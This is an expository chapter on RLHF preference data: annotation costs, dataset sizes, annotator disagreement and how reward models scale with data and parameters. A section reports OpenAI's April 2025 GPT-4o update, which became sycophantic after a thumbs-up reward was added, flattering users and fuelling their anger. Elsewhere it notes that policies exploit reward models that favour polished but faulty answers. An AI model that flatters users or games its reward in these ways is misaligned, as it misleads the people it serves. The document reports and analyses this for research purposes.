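In the Bradley-Terry model, one label carries Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the gap between two responses' scores, where $p$ is the probability that an annotator chooses the first response. After $n$ labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. For an evenly matched pair, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.2. For a pair with a true gap of 3, where annotators choose the higher-scoring response 95% of the time, the same precision takes about 550 labels. Lopsided pairs are less informative because the outcome hardly depends on the exact gap.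 Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the first response's share of choices, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which labels on coin-toss pairs carried no information about which response was better, because neither was. Repeated labels on such a pair can still establish that the gap is close to zero, which helps the reward model to score other responses. Liu and colleagues add that a pair is informative only if its responses also differ in features that the reward model uses. Two identical responses are evenly matched but give the model no information, so choosing informative pairs requires more than finding evenly matched ones.

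Standard practice discards some of this information. Bai and colleagues let annotators say how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone reduces graded preferences to chosen and rejected for training. An eight-point scale could carry up to three bits and a binary choice carries at most one, so this reduction can lose up to two bits, although much of that may reflect how each person uses the scale.

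### How fast the error shrinks

The bits in a label do not say how many labels a reward model needs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derived a bound for a simplified case. They assume that a network converts each prompt and response into $d$ fixed numbers, called features, and that the true score is a weighted sum of them. After $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated weights is at most

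$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at an extreme score gap, so allowing very lopsided pairs loosens the bound. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 68%. Kaplan's pretraining loss falls by only 20% with a tenfold increase in data but, unlike the bound, it includes error that no amount of data can remove.

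The number of features is typically in the thousands. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3, so 200,000 comparisons provide about 49 comparisons per feature for LLaMA and 16 for GPT-3. Laboratories usually train the whole network, which the theorem does not cover. Its constants are also too loose to forecast accuracy, so the useful prediction is the square-root rate.

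That rate holds only for qualities on which the compared responses differed. If no pair compares a joke with a serious reply, a million labels on other pairs may leave the value of humour unknown. To guarantee a good policy, Zhu and colleagues therefore require the comparisons to vary enough in the features of the responses that the best policy would give, a condition called coverage. Their bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one grows as coverage gets worse.

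Even with adequate coverage, the usual fitting method can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons are collected. The policy can pick a rarely compared response that scored high by chance. A pessimistic method rates each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, and with $n$ comparisons its shortfall in the same case shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical substitute for this pessimism.

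The bound also assumes that $n$ counts separate judgements. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. But there are only 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from a ranking together. If annotators ranked each of the 33,000 training prompts once, the rankings carried at most 76 kilobytes of information in total.

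### When people want different things

Collecting more labels averages out independent mistakes. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model had learned what the crowdworkers' choices had in common, without some of their individual errors.

Real differences in taste persist however many labels are collected. Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer brief answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. A reward model with one score per response will score the brief answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and more labels will only make that estimate more precise. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the RLHF objective, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving a brief answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the minority rarely gets the kind of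 answer it wants. If everyone preferred brief answers but chose wrongly 40% of the time, the pooled labels would look the same, and brief answers for everyone would be the right result. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know who supplied each label.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) offers evidence that some apparent noise is real disagreement. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of them probably weighed the two qualities differently, although narrower questions may also be easier to answer correctly. Differences in taste seem to have mattered less for InstructGPT. Its reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training group 69.6% of the time, less than three percentage points below their accuracy for annotators inside it. However, all of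 these annotators worked from the same detailed instructions, which can produce agreement by fixing in advance whose preferences count. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question in the field.

A common statistical remedy gives each annotator a reliability factor that multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores. At a gap of 1, an annotator with a factor of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This allows for careless annotators but still assumes that everybody has the same ranking in mind. As Liu and colleagues note, researchers must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or an individual's.

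Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimate individual preferences without training a separate reward model for each person. They write person $i$'s score as

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

The functions $\phi^j$ measure qualities such as formality or length and are the same for everyone, while the weight $\lambda_i^j$ is how much person $i$ cares about quality $j$. Learning the functions takes a large dataset, but learning a new user's weights takes only 10 to 20 comparisons.

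They tested this on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world who often disagreed. Accuracy in predicting individual choices rose with more training data and with larger reward models, though larger models helped less as the data grew. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method was 10–15% more accurate than a single shared reward model. Pooling tastes into one score may also partly explain why the 15 million StackExchange comparisons produced no trend on subjective evaluations.

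The PRISM curves largely describe simulated people. The method needs prompts shared between users, and the original dataset has none, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the users and produce 50 preferences per prompt. They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, using shared functions learned from simulated users. After each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which carry at most 15 bits, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Most existing datasets lack judgements from several people on the same pair, and collecting them means paying for more labels without adding new prompts or responses.

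## Where comparisons come from and what limits their number

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons per game to train programs to play Atari games. In 2023, Meta used about 1.4 million comparisons for its chatbot model Llama 2. Comparisons now come from a wider range of people, including website visitors and forum users who weren't trying to train a model.

| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Who labelled, and how |
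|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks and Atari games (Christiano and colleagues) | 2017 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Contractors picked the better of two short clips |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 2020 | 64,832 | Contractors compared two summaries on a nine-point scale |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million | Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time |
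| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 2022 | Over 160,000 | Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | About 1.4 million | Paid annotators picked the better of two responses |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | About 40,000 | Paid annotators graded how much better one response was |
| Arena 140K | 2025 | About 140,000 | Visitors to a public website voted between two unnamed models |
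| *WorldPM* (Wang and colleagues) | 2025 | About 15 million | StackExchange users voted on answers |

InstructGPT's figure is a range because its paper counts prompts, each of which yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

The leading laboratories no longer publish their totals. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls collecting and processing preference data the most opaque part of post-training, and notes that suppliers' contracts often restrict its release. The small paid dataset from 2025 reflects only what someone was willing to release, so it doesn't show that laboratories are buying fewer comparisons.

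### Paying people to compare

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, which at the US minimum wage came to about \$36, or 0.7 cents each. The computation for the same experiment cost about \$25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, since labour already cost about as much as computation.

Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. The summarisation project needed thousands of hours for its training set, and even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison. Some of that time went into quality control. In an earlier OpenAI project, annotators had liked summaries that researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave annotators paid training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and held office hours. Before comparing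 two summaries, annotators wrote down what each one seemed to mean without seeing the original post, because this exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden.

The researchers usually bought one label per comparison, choosing quantity over quality in this respect. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it cost three times as much. Discarding the labels that annotators felt least sure about made the reward model worse, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others didn't help.

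Labels also go out of date. A laboratory that improves its policy has to keep buying labels just to keep the reward model's training data representative of the policy's current output. The project's last reward model trained on about 17,600 more comparisons than the one before it. These additional comparisons made up over a quarter of the final total, and each included a summary from the newest fine-tuned model or from a policy built on it.

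Pay has risen as laboratories have sought more expert annotators. Of the 21 summarisation annotators who answered a survey in 2020, one had a doctorate. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by October 2026 recruiters were advertising \$400 an hour for lawyers, \$170 for condensed matter physicists and up to \$120 for software engineers. Experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

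AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks advertisements on the platforms' own job boards, gives a median of \$90 an hour for mathematics and science work open to US residents in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the median was \$300 on one platform and \$24 on another. Actual earnings may differ from these advertised rates.

At two minutes per comparison, a label costs \$3 if the annotator earns \$90 an hour and about \$13 at \$400 an hour. Two minutes is optimistic for expert work. If a lawyer paid \$400 an hour needs 15 minutes to compare two legal memos, the label costs \$100, about 14,000 times as much as an Atari label.

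### What the data industry sells now

Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023, recruits professionals to produce training data for AI companies. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that it pays 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was \$614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. By June, revenue was running at \$2 billion a year. Mercor's competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

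At \$3 each, the \$4 million that Mercor pays out in a single day would buy about 1.3 million comparisons, nearly as many as in Llama 2's dataset. Cost therefore doesn't stop a rich laboratory from collecting more ordinary comparisons.

Much of the spending goes to work other than comparisons. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature republished by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), follows a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They made up questions that a chatbot user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours. According to the article, the work changed because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful. A list of criteria can also be applied to any later answer to the same question, whereas a comparison label applies only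 to the two responses the annotator saw.

The change in what laboratories buy suggests that they expect to gain more from spending on criteria than from spending the same amount on another million comparisons. This is weak evidence about returns, because buyers can follow fashion and nobody outside the laboratories has seen their experiments. The change also makes the industry's revenue a poor guide to how many comparisons people make.

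Smaller buyers have other problems. Lambert says a typical contract is worth about \$500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and the supplier work out what they want. Suppliers can't meet all the demand, so they favour well-known customers with big budgets. Lambert also says few teams have enough staff time to make full use of the data they buy. The work is unstable for annotators too. One annotator writes that her first project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled.

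### Votes that people have already cast

Forum answers cost almost nothing to label, because users have already voted on them. Wang and colleagues built each comparison by picking two answers to the same question at random and subtracting each answer's downvotes from its upvotes. They treated the answer with the higher score as the preferred one.

Forums differ greatly in how useful their votes are. Wang and colleagues took 800,000 comparisons from each of three sites, trained a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set, and tested how often each copy picked the better response on standard benchmarks.

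| Source of votes | Choices made by chatbot users | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% | 60.7% |

Votes from StackExchange, a technical question-and-answer site, produced better results than votes from the other two forums on every test. Votes on mathematics alone did almost as well as votes from the whole site, even though the benchmarks also cover chat and safety. The qualities voters reward in a proof seem to carry over to other kinds of answer.

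But the supply of good votes is finite. Wang and colleagues gathered as many StackExchange posts and votes as they could, which gave them 15 million comparisons. Pairing more answers to the same questions would add comparisons but no new votes. Doubling the dataset any other way would require another source, and the two they tested were worse. A laboratory also can't ask forum users to judge the responses for which its reward model's scores are uncertain. Forum users vote on what other people wrote, so their votes don't cover the mistakes peculiar to a new policy.

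### Feedback from the people using the product

A chatbot's users can judge its latest responses to questions they really asked. Lambert describes several ways to collect these judgments. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses side by side, which yields an ordinary comparison. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is simpler. It records one bit about a single response rather than a comparison, but some training methods can use that bit directly. When users of a coding tool accept or delete a suggested edit, they give a similar signal without being asked.

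Users could supply far more labels than any laboratory could pay for by the hour. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If one in a thousand clicked thumbs up or thumbs down once a week, OpenAI would get 900,000 labels a week, nearly 14 times as many as in the summarisation dataset.

Users also know things that annotators don't, such as what they meant by the question and whether the answer suited them. That brings their feedback closer to the reports of consequences that Silver and Sutton want. But a user who gives feedback right after reading a reply knows only its first consequence, which is how it made them feel.

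#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw the effect of this in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it began releasing on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

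OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came about. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked good when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

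A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose that the total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

and that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. With a weight $w$ of 0.3, flattery loses by 0.4 points overall. With a weight of 0.6, it wins by 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the RLHF objective, the first weight makes flattering replies about 55 times less likely relative to frank ones, and the second makes them about 7 times more likely. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers are invented, but they show that the model's behaviour can reverse even though neither reward has changed.

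Collecting more clicks would not have helped, because the problem was that users like being agreed with.

OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Before release, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it. These users liked the model. But the test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to seek, so it was poorly suited to showing whether the model sought approval too much. OpenAI did not require a test specifically for sycophancy before a release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the user data was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

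This wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs reward. It also called its explanation an early assessment. It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably amplified the shift, and that memory made the problem worse in some cases. Still, OpenAI had all the data, and it blamed the plentiful thumbs signal for weakening a better one.

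OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy in GPT‑4o mostly give more weight to scarcer judgements. The company promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, and to take hands-on testing by its own experts more seriously. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure and produces fewer labels.

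#### Paying people to read users' conversations

OpenAI now pays people to judge responses to its users' prompts. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that the company uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

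Having contractors judge users' conversations gives a laboratory prompts from real life and judges who have no personal reason to enjoy the flattery. But human reading time is again a limit, and a few hundred people can review only a tiny share of what hundreds of millions of users write. Contractors also have to guess what the user wanted. Privacy is a further constraint. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the conversations for personal details, but it acknowledges that some get through. A person who worked with the prompts did not think users would imagine a contractor reading them.

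### Human hours and computer chips

Computing power is growing faster than human labour can. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of this growth comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. Annotators read no faster in 2026 than in 2020, and the responses they read are often longer.

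How much this matters depends on how fast the number of comparisons needs to grow. Suppose a laboratory starts with 1.4 million comparisons, as Meta did, pays \$3 for each, and multiplies its computation by 2.5 each year.

| Growth in comparisons | Needed after 5 years | Cost | Needed after 10 years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In step with computation (2.5-fold a year) | 137 million | \$410 million | 13 billion | \$40 billion |
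| As the square root of computation (1.6-fold a year) | 14 million | \$41 million | 137 million | \$410 million |

The second row uses the rule Hoffmann and colleagues found for pretraining, in which the best amount of text grows roughly as the square root of the computation. Nobody has shown that human feedback follows the same rule, and the amount of feedback needed could be even lower because a trained reward model can score any number of responses.

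Under the square-root rule, ordinary comparisons remain affordable for a long time. Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so \$410 million spread over a decade would be a very small expense. If the number of comparisons instead had to grow as fast as computation, the tenth year's dataset would cost as much as Anthropic now spends on computation in a year. It would also take 445 million hours of reading, or a year's work for over 220,000 full-time annotators.

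Expert comparisons run out much sooner. At \$100 each, even the 137 million comparisons in the slower scenario would cost nearly \$14 billion, and at 15 minutes each they would take 34 million hours. A laboratory can pay more to attract lawyers and physicists from other work, but training a new physicist takes years.

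## How reward models improve with more comparisons and more parameters

In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues studied seven reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that each doubling of the comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the parameters added about 1.8.

At those rates, doubling the size of the reward model helps as much as roughly tripling the number of comparisons. The experiment also varied model size much more than dataset size. Three doublings of the data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, added about 3 points, while more than six doublings of model size, from the smallest model to the largest, added about 11. A larger reward model also needs no extra annotators, because part of its advantage comes from pretraining.

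The larger reward model also did better on unfamiliar material. Stiennon and colleagues trained two reward models only on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then tested them on summaries of news articles as well. On the news articles, the model with 1.3 billion parameters matched annotators' choices 62.4% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion matched them 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the annotators matched each other. The larger model still favored longer summaries too much. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

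Anthropic's researchers saw much the same pattern in conversations with a chatbot. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and the number of parameters.

Later results were less consistent. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four datasets, which held between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons. The gain in accuracy depended on the dataset. On RewardBench, a public set of tests for reward models, more comparisons didn't always help and sometimes lowered the score. The figure of 1.1 points per doubling therefore describes models trained on one dataset and tested on more comparisons of the same kind.

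### Pretraining on forum votes

Human comparisons are expensive, so Anthropic looked for a way to train reward models with fewer of them. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. In this stage, the reward model learned from millions of pairs taken from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that reversed suspected vandalism. They then trained the model on a small dataset for a specific task, such as comparing summaries or judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant.

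The extra stage helped most when the final dataset was tiny and the model was large. With 500 pairs, models with more than about a billion parameters improved significantly, while smaller ones did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, large models still improved, but less.

Training the model to predict which of two forum answers had more votes worked less well than a cruder method, which surprised some of the researchers. In the cruder method, the model saw each answer twice, once tagged "good" and once tagged "bad", and learned to score the version with the right tag higher. With 500 pairs, this raised later accuracy by about 5 points more than learning directly from votes did, and with 5,000 pairs, by about 2 points more. Askell and colleagues suggest that a detailed ranking of forum answers can conflict with the ranking a later task requires, so the model has to unlearn it.

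The experiment showed that forum votes can make a small set of human comparisons more useful. It varied the sizes of the final dataset and the model but did not study how the forum stage scales, so it left open whether results keep improving as the number of votes grows.

### WorldPM: 15 million comparisons

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, studied that problem with their 15 million StackExchange comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters as reward models, using each comparison once per model.

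The training loss fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data. In the 72-billion-parameter run, it also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, as the gradients used to update the parameters briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but a single drop in one run is weak evidence of that.

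The more informative results come from 12 test sets that have nothing to do with StackExchange. Wang and colleagues sorted them into three kinds.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more comparisons on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Reject a well-written response that contains a planted error or misses the question | Falls as a power law at all three sizes |
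| Objective (6 sets) | Pick the correct response in coding, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions | Falls on all six for the 72-billion model, on two for the 7-billion model and on none for the 1.5-billion model |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Match the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Levels off early or rises at every size |

The adversarial result matters for training because policies learn to exploit reward models that give high scores to polished but faulty responses. If more data reliably reduces that weakness, too little data must be part of the cause.

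On objective tests, whether more data helped depended on the size of the model. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on following instructions, but its loss rose on graduate-level science questions and on a harder coding test. A laboratory that had experimented only at this size would have concluded that reward models learn nothing about science from forum votes, which was false for the larger model. Engineers usually forecast pretraining loss from small pilot runs, but such runs would miss a trend that appears only in large models.

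### Correcting for length and formatting

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding progress on the subjective tests. People often favour longer responses with headings and bullet points, and forum voters do too, to some extent. On held-out StackExchange comparisons, the reward model learned this preference almost at once. Very early in training, it agreed with voters 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Over the rest of training, the first figure stayed about level while the second rose with the logarithm of the data, so the model was mostly learning the exceptions to the preference for length.

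A reward model that has shed its bias towards length will look worse on a test whose judges share that bias. To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues replaced the plain gap between two responses' scores with

$$R = aD + \sum_k w_k Z_k$$

where $D$ is the reward model's score gap and the $Z_k$ are the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They chose the weights $a$ and $w_k$ to predict each test's labels as well as possible. This gives every reward model the best available correction for the judges' taste in style, so what still separates two reward models is mostly how well they judge content.

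With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter model at predicting the choices of chatbot users and trained annotators, but remained slightly behind at predicting GPT-4's choices. The correction barely changed results on the trained annotators' labels, perhaps because those annotators followed strict guidelines that left less room for style to affect their choices.

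More data still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues don't establish why. They suspect that StackExchange voters and the judges in these tests disagree about other qualities that nobody has measured, such as emotional tone. Noisy test labels limit any reward model's measured accuracy, but that limit would not make the loss rise. Overconfidence would, because wide score gaps increase the loss when labels are noisy. However, the weight $a$ rules out much of that explanation because it rescales the gaps to fit each test.

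A laboratory can improve its predictions of taste by using a larger model, but not by adding votes from the same forum.

### What forum votes add to a purchased dataset

A reward model trained on StackExchange can also serve as a starting point for fine-tuning, as in Anthropic's scheme. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three open preference datasets of very different sizes, starting once from the ordinary language model and once from WorldPM. Averaging their style-corrected results for the 72-billion-parameter model by type of test shows how many percentage points of accuracy the StackExchange training added.

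| Fine-tuning dataset | Comparisons | Objective tests | Adversarial tests | Chatbot users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +1.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | +3.3 | −0.5 | +1.8 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The benefit shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows, and Askell and colleagues also saw it shrink between 500 and 5,000 pairs. Dataset size is probably not the only cause, since the three datasets also differ in content and quality.

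The same figures give a rough estimate of how many purchased labels the free forum votes can replace. On the objective tests, the model that combined WorldPM with 7,000 comparisons averaged 74.9%. Without WorldPM, 100,000 comparisons gave 72.2% and 800,000 gave 78.1%. The votes therefore replaced more than 90,000 comparisons for someone buying only 7,000, but added very little for someone who already had the largest set.

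Chatbot users' choices followed the same order, which complicates the finding that more votes don't improve results on subjective tests. WorldPM on its own got no better at predicting those choices as its training data grew, but it was a better starting point for learning them from other labels. Askell and colleagues' idea of unlearning a forum's ranking would explain both results. The model would learn to detect useful qualities from the votes, then learn how much weight to give each one from the later labels.

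The Qwen team also compared two 72-billion-parameter reward models in its own training pipeline, one that started from WorldPM and one that didn't. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based model scored 78.1 on an internal creative writing test, compared with 73.5 for the other policy, and 64.5 compared with 56.6 on coding. Language models grade these internal tests, so the gain in writing reflects an AI judge's preferences.

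### More prompts or more responses

A laboratory with money for a fixed number of labels can collect many responses to a few prompts or a few responses to many. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared these options using 11,000 mathematics questions. In one set of runs, they used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the share of questions from an eighth to all.

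A training set of 55,000 examples can contain 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions, or 40 solutions to each of an eighth of those questions. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of questions and solutions, then used each model to choose the best of 4 or of 64 solutions to 500 new problems. When the training sets were the same size, the reward models trained on more questions chose better. Their lead was wider with 64 solutions, where a reward model has more chances to pick a convincing wrong one.

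Adding questions while keeping 40 solutions per question improved results almost linearly, with no sign of a plateau over an eightfold range. The gains must eventually slow because a selector's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but this range is too short to show where that happens.

A likely reason for the advantage is that the correct solutions to one problem all end in the same answer. A reward model can learn to recognise that answer, which is useless on any other problem. Training on new problems forces it to learn something about the reasoning.

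These labels record whether a solution is correct, which can be checked against an answer key. They don't measure taste, and the advice may not carry over to labels that do, because if each label goes to a new prompt, there are no repeated judgements to help distinguish mistakes from minority views.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also grew a dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000 general chatbot requests with 300 comparisons on each. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Such a stand-in, called a gold reward model, lets experimenters measure the "true" quality of any response. Aouad and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest true quality its picks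 reached.

This measures something more useful than accuracy, namely how good the chosen responses are. It grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$. A simple model of the problem predicts this shape. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and if qualities are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any response outside that set. The most the data can do is to find the best of those $2M$, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve is limited. If every response is relevant to the prompt, the gain over an average response satisfies

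$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)}$$

The limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Using 500 times as much data therefore raises the limit by 37%, and another tenfold increase would raise it by a further 8%.

The curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained almost as much, at 99.0%, although the square-root version did significantly better for two larger reward models. The theory's success is a little surprising because it assumes that a label on one response teaches nothing about others, whereas reward models are meant to generalise from one response to another. The experiment also did not include human disagreement. When Aouad and colleagues added artificial noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the plain logarithm and the square-root version fitted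 about equally well.

Neither experiment varied the quality of the comparisons, which can matter more than their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on almost every popular open preference dataset, one at a time and then all together. None of them, even the one trained on all the datasets, outperformed a reward model trained on a curated mixture.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

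Developers train reward models in order to improve policies. Askell and colleagues expected in 2021 that policies would improve "roughly in proportion" to the reward models that scored them. If so, a laboratory could choose a reward model by its benchmark results and avoid the expense of training a policy with each candidate.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the model must pick the one acceptable response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Malik and colleagues preferred tests with right answers because preferences are subjective. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork project scored highest, at 84.1%, ahead of models nine times its size. This is further evidence that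 good data can make up for a smaller model.

Reward models' scores on the benchmark were a good predictor of their performance in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

Benchmark scores predicted results less well in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Poor reward models produced poorer policies, but once a reward model scored about 50% on the benchmark, the policy ended up near 60, and reward models that scored as high as 68.5% did no better. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, particularly those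 built on a different base model from the policy. Reward models also did badly when their training prompts were of a different kind from those used in reinforcement learning. Other benchmarks showed the same difference between the two methods.

A benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, usually from many different models. In reinforcement learning, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) emphasises, the reward model scores only responses from the policy being trained, and those change during training. A reward model can be excellent at telling a strong model's answer from a weak model's but poor at ranking eight similar answers from one policy.

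Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps. A reward model counts as correct even if it scores the better response only 0.01 higher, but a gap that small has little effect on training. At $\beta = 0.1$, it makes the better response only about 1.1 times more likely relative to the other, while a gap of a full point makes it about 22,000 times more likely. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore change a policy by very different amounts.

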